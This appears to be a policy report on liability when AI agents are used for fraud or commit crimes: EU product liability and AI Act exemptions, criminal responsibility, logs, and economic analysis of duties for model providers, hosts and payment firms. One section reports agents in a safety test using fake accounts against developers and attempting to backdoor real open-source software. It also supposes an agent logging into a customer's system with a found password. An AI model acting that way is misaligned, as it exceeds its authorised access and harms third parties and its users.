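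Most of the legal tests also assume that the supplier keeps an account for each user. Courts ask whether the supplier profited from a criminal's orders or kept serving him after a warning. Someone who publishes a free framework earns nothing from a download and has no service to withdraw if the police tell him that a user is a thief. Deleting the public copy of Cairn would not have affected the altered version in Hong Kong, and would mainly have inconvenienced the honest testers.

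The author controls what the package contains when he releases it. He can make the agent ask before it spends money or logs in somewhere new, and make it record what it did. A determined criminal will remove these settings, but they are much more useful for people like the bookkeeper, who will probably leave them as they are. Widder and Nafus suggest that developers ask what their product makes easier or harder. That question suits a framework's author better than any rule about customers, because he can answer it before anyone downloads the package.

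### Where the open-source exemptions end

European legislators have largely exempted open-source developers from product liability. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting code in a public repository isn't commercial in itself, and a non-profit that gives software away is normally exempt too.

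The exemption ends when the author charges for the software. It also ends if users must provide personal data, unless the author uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility with other programs. If a company builds a free framework into a product it sells, a victim can hold the company liable for defects in the framework, while the framework's author stays exempt. Mailroom's developer couldn't defend himself by saying that a volunteer wrote the faulty part.

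A company that sells a framework is liable for a defective add-on if it built the add-on in, agreed to its integration or presented it as part of the product. Under the preamble to the European Union's directive, merely making add-ons technically possible or recommending certain brands doesn't count as agreement. A company that markets other people's add-ons as official features therefore takes on much more risk than one that only publishes instructions for writing them.

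The directive also has a rule for online platforms where consumers buy from traders. If a platform gives the impression that it is the seller, an injured person can ask it to name either a responsible business in the EU or its own supplier. If the platform does not do so within a month, it is liable itself. This gives a marketplace a reason to find out who publishes its add-ons, though the rule is unlikely to cover free add-ons from hobbyists.

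An agent hosted and sold by subscription is not exempt. Under the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This is nearly the opposite of Matthias's conclusion about the adaptive lift. The manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The harm must also be a kind the directive covers, such as the loss of a family's only copies of its photographs.

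The AI Act exempts AI systems released under a free licence, but the exemption removes few duties. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, explains that it doesn't cover systems that count as high-risk, systems that do something the Act prohibits, or systems with transparency duties, such as those that talk directly to people. The Act puts few duties on any other systems. An agent released under a free licence that emails a firm's customers may still have to disclose that it is an AI. The author of a free tool that another company builds into a high-risk system does get some relief, because he doesn't have to write documentation for that company.

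Authors can lose this exemption more easily than the directive's. Under the European Commission's *Recital 103*, part of the Act's preamble, an author loses it by making money from the software in almost any way, including by selling technical support, except in dealings between very small businesses. The directive's preamble mentions only supplying software in exchange for a price or personal data. An author who gives a framework away and sells advice on using it clearly loses the Act's exemption but might argue that he keeps the directive's.

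Neither exemption makes much difference to Cairn's author, because even if he had charged for Cairn, neither law would entitle a company to compensation for a break-in.

### A crime nobody asked for

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent finds a password in an old email from a customer, logs in to the customer's accounts system and approves the firm's invoice. It would be a crime if a person did that, but the bookkeeper only wanted the firm to get paid.

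*KI-agent brukte falske kontoer mot ekte utviklere* (Mehammer, 2026) reports on a British safety test in which several agents went well beyond their tasks. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an agent, probably in the same test, that spent 34 hours trying to tamper with software that real people use.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme and hires people through freelance sites to register the company and hold its meetings. Agents can already hire people through a site called RentAHuman, where one advert asked for somebody to meet the agent's user at a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi, but the site is still closer to a demonstration than a criminal workforce.

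Krook concludes that possibly nobody is guilty of running the pyramid scheme. Under the law, a program can't commit a crime, the user didn't intend one, and the developer didn't foresee one. The hired helpers are guilty only if they knew what they were helping with. English law has long had a rule for helpers who don't know they are part of a crime. In an old case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed part of it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder and the wife was not. But that rule places the guilt on whoever knowingly started the scheme, and in Krook's example nobody did.

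Krook assesses the liability of four parties in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 answers. The party is clearly liable in one and not liable in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected. These totals make the gap in responsibility look bigger than it is, because five of the nine are for the AI agent, which no court could convict in any scenario, and because only one party has to be guilty for somebody to answer for a crime.

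To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired helpers where the risk has become common knowledge, and a new offence of knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards. For AI developers, Krook borrows an Australian idea that lets a court infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. A company that barely tested its agents could be reckless even if no employee was. Developers would also be strictly liable for harm to society as a whole, much as chemical manufacturers are for pollution.

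Krook compares the user to the keeper of an animal. In England, the keeper of a dangerous species must pay for the damage it does even if he was careful, and so must the owner of a dog he knew was dangerous. The bookkeeper would be liable in the same way if she knew that her agent lacked safeguards or had a record of breaking into things.

But the law on animals makes keepers pay compensation and doesn't make them criminals. The comparison therefore supports making the building firm compensate the customer, but does little to justify prosecuting the bookkeeper. Krook also concedes that a user can't know an agent is dangerous if it has never misbehaved before. The rule would therefore miss the first crime of each kind.

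Strict liability works best on people who can reduce the risk. A chemical company can build a stronger tank, but a subscriber to a hosted agent can do little except limit the accounts it may use. Someone running a free framework can change much more, so the case for holding them strictly liable is stronger. The case is weakest for the hired helpers, who may earn a few dollars for an errand and have no way to investigate the person behind it. The proposal for companies doesn't fit a lone volunteer who writes a framework, because a volunteer has no corporate policies for a court to examine.

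Existing law also covers more than Krook's table suggests. The customer could sue the building firm for carelessly giving an agent free access to a mailbox full of passwords, though the firm might reply that nobody would have expected a break-in. If the bookkeeper then read what the agent had done and restarted it unchanged, she would knowingly be taking a risk, which is enough to make her guilty of some crimes.

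### What each part promises

Burgess would divide responsibility part by part, using Promise Theory, which he developed about twenty years ago for computer systems whose parts act independently. In this theory, a promise is any signal of what something will do, so the shape of a door handle counts as a promise that the door will open. Nobody can make a promise on behalf of anyone else, and whoever accepts an offer is responsible for accepting it.

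In the bookkeeper's case, the model provider is responsible for how its model answered the request. Whoever owns the agent is responsible for acting on the answer, even if it was a bad one, and for repairing the damage to outsiders. The bookkeeper is responsible for using the arrangement. If the maker of a hosted agent had advertised that the agent always asks before logging in somewhere new, and it didn't ask, the maker would have broken a promise. An investigation can sensibly start by comparing what each supplier promised with what happened.

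However, this approach rewards suppliers for promising little. Free software usually comes with a notice that the author guarantees nothing, and a commercial supplier could use the same notice. The Product Liability Directive limits this tactic, because neither contract terms nor warnings excuse the maker of an unsafe product. The customer whose system the agent entered had also accepted no promise from anyone.

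Burgess's scheme tends to move responsibility towards the user, who often knows least about how the parts work. Booter operators similarly said that responsibility lay with their customers. Burgess also acknowledges that a chain of many agents may have no single logical end, so a court would still have to decide who pays. He expects society to eventually treat advanced agents as responsible in their own right, first like minors and later like adults. Krook rejects this because punishing an agent achieves nothing if its user can start another.

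### Identifiers and activity logs

Both approaches depend on knowing what happened and whose agent it was. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems, so that people dealing with an agent could find out about it and investigators would know whom to question. In another paper that year, Chan and other colleagues assessed several ways to track agents, including activity logs. In 2026 Arbel, Salib and Goldstein proposed grouping a user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" that would have its own money and that a court could fine.

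Krook objects that a punished agent can return under a new identifier. That is a good reason not to punish agents, but it matters less if identifiers are meant to trace owners, as car number plates are. A bigger difficulty is that criminals can run agents without identifiers. Websites could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, but then somebody would have to issue identifiers to people who run free frameworks and check who they are. The know-your-customer problem would then pass from the framework's author to the issuer.

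As of 2026, shopping has gone furthest in adopting ways to identify agents and record what users authorised them to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to keep a signed record of what a user authorised an agent to buy. The following month, Visa announced a system that helps shops recognise approved agents. Neither was designed for an agent that logs in to systems without permission. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but the EU has postponed its rules for those systems to 2027 and 2028, and an agent that chases invoices would rarely count as high-risk.

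In a dispute, an identifier could show that the agent belonged to the building firm, but not who had typed the instruction. A full log would show that the bookkeeper had asked only for payment, which would be her best defence against a criminal charge. It would also show whether the agent had asked permission to use the customer's password and she had clicked "yes" without reading, but not why the model made the suggestion.

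With a free framework, the bookkeeper might have the only copy of the log and could delete it. The maker of a hosted agent would hold the log itself, but if it withheld the log in a claim under the Product Liability Directive, the court would presume a defect. The court may also presume a defect if the maker never kept a log. It must do so if a defect is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons and the claimant has shown that one is likely.

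The Cairn panels were logs of this kind, and outsiders could read them only because the users had failed to secure them. They are strong evidence of intent because they held the users' own instructions, which totaled fewer than 100 Chinese characters in the largest campaign. But users can also write false statements in a log. The files of the group that Unit 42 investigated described each operation as client-approved security testing, and an investigator would have to ask the supposed clients whether that was true.

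## Which supplier should carry the duty to prevent harm?

After the theft from the building firm, each supplier could argue that somebody else was better placed to prevent it. Economists who study law test that argument by setting blame aside and asking who could prevent such a theft most cheaply, and whether a legal duty would make that person or company do it.

### Cheap prevention, gatekeepers and empty pockets

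In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the least expense. That may be the person who did the harm, the victim or somebody else (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998). If bargaining were free, people would agree in advance on who should take care, but a bookkeeper can't negotiate with every company whose products a thief might use.

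Calabresi wanted to keep the total of several costs low, which Pardolesi and Tassone list in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* as the costs of accidents, avoiding them, spreading losses, and running the system. The cost of running the system matters for Mailroom because a court that investigated all six parties could easily spend more than the $50,000 at stake.

Often nobody knows which party could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) suggests that the cost of the harm should then fall on whoever can most easily get that party to act. This is a reason to place the cost on a model provider rather than a victim, since the provider already has contracts with developers and can change the terms.

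Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who did not commit a wrong but could have disrupted it by refusing to cooperate. He had in mind cases such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the idea to the internet and set out Kraakman's four conditions for such a duty:

- the misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties can't deter it
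- gatekeepers don't have enough reason of their own to prevent it
- gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers"
- legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people who deal with the gatekeeper. Mailroom easily meets the condition about penalties, because the police can't find its customer. It has the most trouble meeting the condition about reliable prevention, because a thief who loses access to one model can usually get his phishing emails from another.

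Penalties also fail when the wrongdoer can't pay them in full. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. He will treat a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one, so he takes too little care and engages in risky activities too often. He also has little reason to buy insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses he would never have to pay.

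Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes wrongdoers who can't pay from those the law can't catch. If courts reach only one wrongdoer in fifty, they could in principle charge him fifty times the loss, so that the average penalty equals the loss, but multiplying the penalty has no effect on a thief who has already spent the money.

One of Shavell's remedies is to make someone connected with the wrongdoer liable too. This reduces risk to the extent that that party has assets to lose and can control what the wrongdoer does.

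### What a check is worth

Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers. One of them is a criminal who will cause $100,000 of loss, and nobody knows which one. Checking every customer's identity and business would, on average, halve that loss, preventing $50,000, or $50 per customer. The checks are therefore worth doing if each costs less than $50. But the amount the provider will spend on them depends on how much of the loss it has to pay.

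| What the provider does | Share of the loss it pays | Most a check is worth to the public | Most the provider would spend on a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everyone | 2% | $50 | $1 |
| Checks everyone | All | $50 | $50 |
| Checks everyone, but half the prevented harm reappears elsewhere | All | $25 | $50 |
| Checks ten customers picked out by monitoring | 2% | $4,000 | $80 |
| Checks ten customers picked out by monitoring | All | $4,000 | $4,000 |

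A provider that pays 2 per cent of the loss saves only $1,000, or $1 a customer, by checking everyone. Its share could well be that small if a court blamed the thief for nearly everything, or if only one victim in fifty found out which model the thief used.

Full liability fixes this only if the check prevents the crime. When a blocked criminal moves to a competitor, the provider avoids all liability for his thefts, but the victims avoid only part of their losses. If half the harm reappears, a fully liable provider will pay for checks costing between $25 and $50, which is more than the harm they prevent. The share that reappears may be higher than half, since attacks returned to normal about six weeks after the FBI's 2022 booter seizures.

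The last two rows of the table assume that monitoring software picks out ten customers and that the criminal is among them 80 per cent of the time. Checking those ten prevents an average loss of $40,000, or $4,000 per check. Checking the other 990 would prevent another $10,000 on average, so it is worthwhile only if each check costs less than about $10.

Even a provider liable for only 2 per cent of the harm would spend up to $80 on each of the ten checks. But it would save only $800 altogether, so it would not buy monitoring software for, say, $5,000, even though the software is worth up to $40,000 to the public. A small share of liability may therefore be enough to make a provider act on warnings it already gets, but far too small to make it look for new ones.

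### The customers who did nothing wrong

So far the example leaves out the effect on the 999 honest customers. Some will refuse to send a passport, and others will give up halfway through the form. If 20 of them leave and each loses $500 by doing so, the checks cost the public another $10,000, which lowers the value of each check from $50 to $40. The example also assumes that the criminal doesn't adapt, for instance by keeping his use below the level that triggers the software.

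A provider can also close an account without checking it. In an economic model of online platforms on The Laboratorium (2023), a blog about internet law, the platform knows only the probability that an item is harmful. It can remove the item unchecked, leave it up, or pay to find out.

In the example, each of the ten flagged customers has an 8 per cent chance of being the criminal, so each represents $8,000 of expected loss. Suppose the provider is fully liable and makes $1,200 a year from each. A check would halve the expected loss to $4,000, which is still more than the account earns. The provider therefore does best by closing all ten accounts, at least nine of which belong to honest people. That might be reasonable if the honest customers could switch to another provider at no cost, but a fully liable provider would close their accounts however much they lost.

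### Comparing the suppliers

The table applies the theory to four kinds of supplier. The answers assume a lawful company that isn't trying to attract criminals.

| Supplier | Can it see the harm? | Can it stop it? | Can it pay? | Can criminals easily replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | It sees requests, but often not who is behind them | It can refuse requests or close the account | The largest can | Yes for routine writing, less so for the newest abilities |
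| Framework author | No | Only by changing future versions | Usually not | Yes, by keeping a copy |
| Host | It sees complaints and how much computing the customer uses | It can switch off the server | Often | Yes |
| Payment firm | It sees who pays whom | It can close the account | Yes | No if the buyers are ordinary shoppers, yes if they will use cryptocurrency |

The model provider is the strongest candidate when ability to see misuse, control and money are considered together. Its importance may also be growing, because AI can do work that criminals used to buy from one another. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, gives the example of FunkSec, a ransomware group with little apparent skill that briefly became the most prolific in the world in 2024. The security company Check Point found that AI had written much of its code. If a criminal with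 a good model no longer needs a malware developer or a translator, fewer people can refuse to help him. But the Global Initiative also describes criminals using Chinese models and stolen ChatGPT accounts, and a duty on one American provider would do nothing about either.

Framework authors are the worst candidates for this duty. Zittrain foresaw in 2006 that once software no longer depended on a central company, people who wanted to stop its misuse would turn to the authors. His example was Grokster, a file-sharing company whose 2005 loss in the U.S. Supreme Court had no practical effect on the use of such software. He thought that authors might have to write programs they could recall or alter after installation, and called authors a "less palatable" group to regulate. A remote off-switch would be a poor safeguard in an agent framework, because a criminal could remove it from his copy, while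 honest users would be running software that the author, or a thief with the author's password, could disable.

Payment firms were an early favourite for online duties. MacCarthy (2010), in *Payment Intermediaries & Online Liability*, summarises the argument that intermediaries can find wrongdoers on the internet more easily than governments can, and so can prevent harm at the lowest cost. That ability also makes people worry about their power. In 2010 several payment companies, including Visa and MasterCard, cut off WikiLeaks, which had published secret American military documents. Its founder, Julian Assange, said this cost it 95 per cent of its revenue, according to *Internet Payment Blockades* (2015). *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of laws that make companies police other companies, warns that badly designed duties create "unaccountable authority". If a bank or model provider drops a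 customer by mistake, the customer may have nobody to appeal to.

Kraakman's theory gets harder to apply when several suppliers could act. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a law review article about securities fraud, points out that scholars had usually imagined a single gatekeeper, although lawyers, bankers and accountants all work on the same deal. Suppose Mailroom's model provider and its host each run a check that catches half of criminals. If the checks work independently, the first prevents $50,000 of losses in the example and the second only $25,000 more. Making both companies fully liable could lead them to pay for the same work twice. But if they split the loss, each takes too little care because it pays only part, as Schäfer and Schönenberger show.

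It makes more sense to give each supplier a different duty. Only the model provider can look for patterns across requests, and the host is the easiest to find when a phishing site appears. The payment firm can connect accounts that everyone else would see as unrelated. Mailroom's developer, who isn't in the table, sells directly to the operator, so he should at least have to know what business his customer is in.

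### Strict liability and insurance

The case for making developers pay regardless of fault is that their engineers know far more than a judge about which precautions they should have taken. A judge has to work that out to decide whether a developer was careless. If the developer pays for the harm in any case, it has a reason to find the best precautions itself.

Strict liability also affects how much risky business a company does. Schäfer and Schönenberger give the example of an activity that is worth 100 to the person doing it, requires 80 in reasonable precautions, and still causes 30 of harm. Under a negligence rule, he takes the precautions, owes nothing and gains 20, although the activity leaves society 10 worse off. Under strict liability, he would also have to pay for the harm, so he would give up the activity.

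The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that the law should treat developing advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, so that strict liability would apply. He would also require insurance, and allow punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company had risked a catastrophe. American courts usually apply strict liability to dangerous activities only if they are also uncommon, as blasting is. That would be a problem for Weil's proposal, because renting out AI models is now an everyday business. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell argues that courts should drop this requirement, because an activity can be both common and dangerous.

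Strict liability gives a provider too little reason to prevent harm when it pays only part of the loss. Suppose that checking all 1,000 customers costs $10 each, or $10,000, and halves losses from $100,000 to $50,000, and that courts make the provider pay 15 per cent of them. Under strict liability, checking cuts the provider's bill from $15,000 to $7,500. The $7,500 saving is less than the cost of the checks, so the provider doesn't check. Under a negligence rule, a provider that checks owes nothing, so it saves the full $15,000 and does check. Shavell's 1986 model gives the same result for wrongdoers with few assets. The result depends on courts charging a careless provider its full share of the losses, including those that checks would have missed.

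Insurance could cover damages that a supplier is too poor to pay. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be $100 a customer without checks and $50 with them. If the insurer can see whether the provider checks, the provider saves money by checking whenever it costs less than $50 a customer. If the insurer can't see, it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured provider has no financial reason to check. Compulsory insurance would then leave the public worse protected. An insurer could probably confirm that a provider runs monitoring software, but would find it harder to tell how carefully the staff follow up its alerts.

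Requiring Mailroom's developer to carry insurance might do more to prevent harm than suing him for damages he couldn't pay. An insurer would want to know who bought his tool before quoting a price, and could easily ask for more than the $1,000 a month he earns from it. But insurers might also quote honest beginners more than they could afford. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that such requirements can keep people with few assets out of activities they ought to be able to take up.

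### Licences for offensive abilities

In *Acting in Self-Defense*, Williams proposes that governments license AI that can attack systems by itself or produce deepfakes in bulk, much as they license explosives and narcotics. Licensed companies would keep audited records of who used the AI and put up money against possible harm, and anyone who wilfully leaked it would face criminal charges. Williams objects that current policy puts the whole burden on victims, who must keep repairing their software while anybody can buy the means to attack it.

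A licence, like other regulation, applies before anyone is hurt, so it can restrain people who will never pay damages. Shavell includes direct regulation among his remedies for that reason. He adds that regulation is only as good as the regulator's rules, and that a company that follows them doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

Williams's proposal is hard to apply to AI because criminals can download a model, which they can't do with morphine. A law against leaks wouldn't apply to a company that lawfully publishes an open-weight model, so publishing would need a licence as well, and other countries would have to agree. The proposal's definition is also broad. Many general models can now find and exploit software flaws, so a regulator would have to license much of the AI industry or narrow the definition and revise it every few months.

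Demanding a large deposit can also shut out firms that might operate safely. Shavell (1986) describes a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but has expected losses of about $100,000 because accidents are rare. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude firms that could afford the expected losses. A licence would also do very little about Mailroom, whose emails need no offensive ability beyond good business English.

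### Duties that begin with a warning

Some laws hold a company responsible for a customer's wrongdoing only once the company knows about it. *Who Do You Sue?*, a paper on platforms and speech, describes the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in the United States and the eCommerce Directive in Europe, which aim to make platforms remove unlawful material that they find or that others report. A similar rule for AI would let providers leave most customers' requests unread, and small companies could afford to comply. It would also be fairer than strict liability, because a company that ignores a good warning has done something wrong.

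A duty that starts with an outside warning also avoids giving model providers a reason to stop monitoring, which they would have if the law held them liable for whatever their own monitoring turned up. Online services faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated CompuServe, an online service, like a bookseller, which isn't responsible for a libel it has no reason to know about. Four years later a state court treated a rival, Prodigy, like a newspaper, because Prodigy screened its users' messages. As Zittrain recounts, the court accepted that Prodigy might now prefer to become more passive. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996.

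A notice rule is weak because it depends on somebody sending the notice. A record company can see a pirated song and find out which site or connection is distributing it. The bookkeeper can see the phishing email and the fake website, and the website's address leads to the host, but nothing in the email shows which model wrote it. Warnings will therefore reach hosts long before they reach model providers, unless the police seize an operator's computers or a security company traces the model.

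Notice rules also lead companies to remove too much. *Who Do You Sue?* explains that deleting a lawful but controversial post is safer and cheaper for a platform than defending it. *Shielding the Messengers* (2012), by the digital rights group CDT, argues more broadly that threats of liability make companies less willing to host other people's material at all. A malicious competitor could also send false notices about an honest developer. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommends a middle course for online platforms that combines a duty of reasonable care with procedural reforms meant to protect useful content. For a model provider, reasonable care would include looking for obvious fraud without waiting for a letter from the police.

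### Spending on defence instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to stay widely available. On that view, policies that depend on keeping models away from criminals, or on making the models behave safely, can't be enough. They call resilience the most neglected defence today and want it to become central. Kapoor and Narayanan laid the groundwork in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

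Resilience is an attractive defence against fraud because it works whichever model the thief used, including one running on his own computer. The building firm could require a second person to approve any payment above $5,000, or its bank could hold the first payment to a new account for a day. Under Calabresi's test, the victim or her bank can be the cheapest avoider, and for a large, unusual payment one of them probably is. Britain acted on a similar idea in October 2024, when it began requiring banks to refund most individuals and very small businesses that fraudsters trick into sending money. The sending and receiving banks share the cost.

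Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that victims who are refunded for their whole loss have no financial reason to take care. Refusing or reducing refunds to careless victims corrects this, and British banks can refuse to refund customers who were grossly negligent.

Williams's complaint about the burden on victims applies here, since a firm with one bookkeeper may have no second person to approve anything. Defence is also slow to build. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that operators of essential services in the United States, such as power and water, are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. Thieves may also move from protected firms to unprotected ones, just as they move from one supplier to another.

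### Evidence that would favour each proposal

| Proposal | What would count in its favour |
|---|---|
| Strict liability with insurance | Insurers charge careful providers much less than careless ones, and few blocked criminals find another model |
| Licences for offensive abilities | Open-weight models fall further behind the best closed ones, and defenders use the extra time to repair their systems |
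| Duties that begin with a warning | Warnings usually arrive while the criminal is still using the account, and few of them are false |
| Defence and resilience | Protected firms lose less, and losses at unprotected firms don't rise to match |

Nobody has published most of these figures for AI services, though some would be easy to collect. When a provider closes an account for fraud, it could share the payment details with its competitors and count how often the same details turn up there within a month. That would give a rough estimate of the share of harm that reappears elsewhere, which was a guess in the worked example. The estimate would be too low, because careful criminals use a new card.

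Providers could also introduce an identity check in some countries several months before others and compare reported fraud, much as researchers compared attacks on British and American targets during the National Crime Agency's adverts. Victims would still report fraud that had moved to another model. If reports fell only among people deceived with the help of that provider's model, the check would have protected the provider more than the public.
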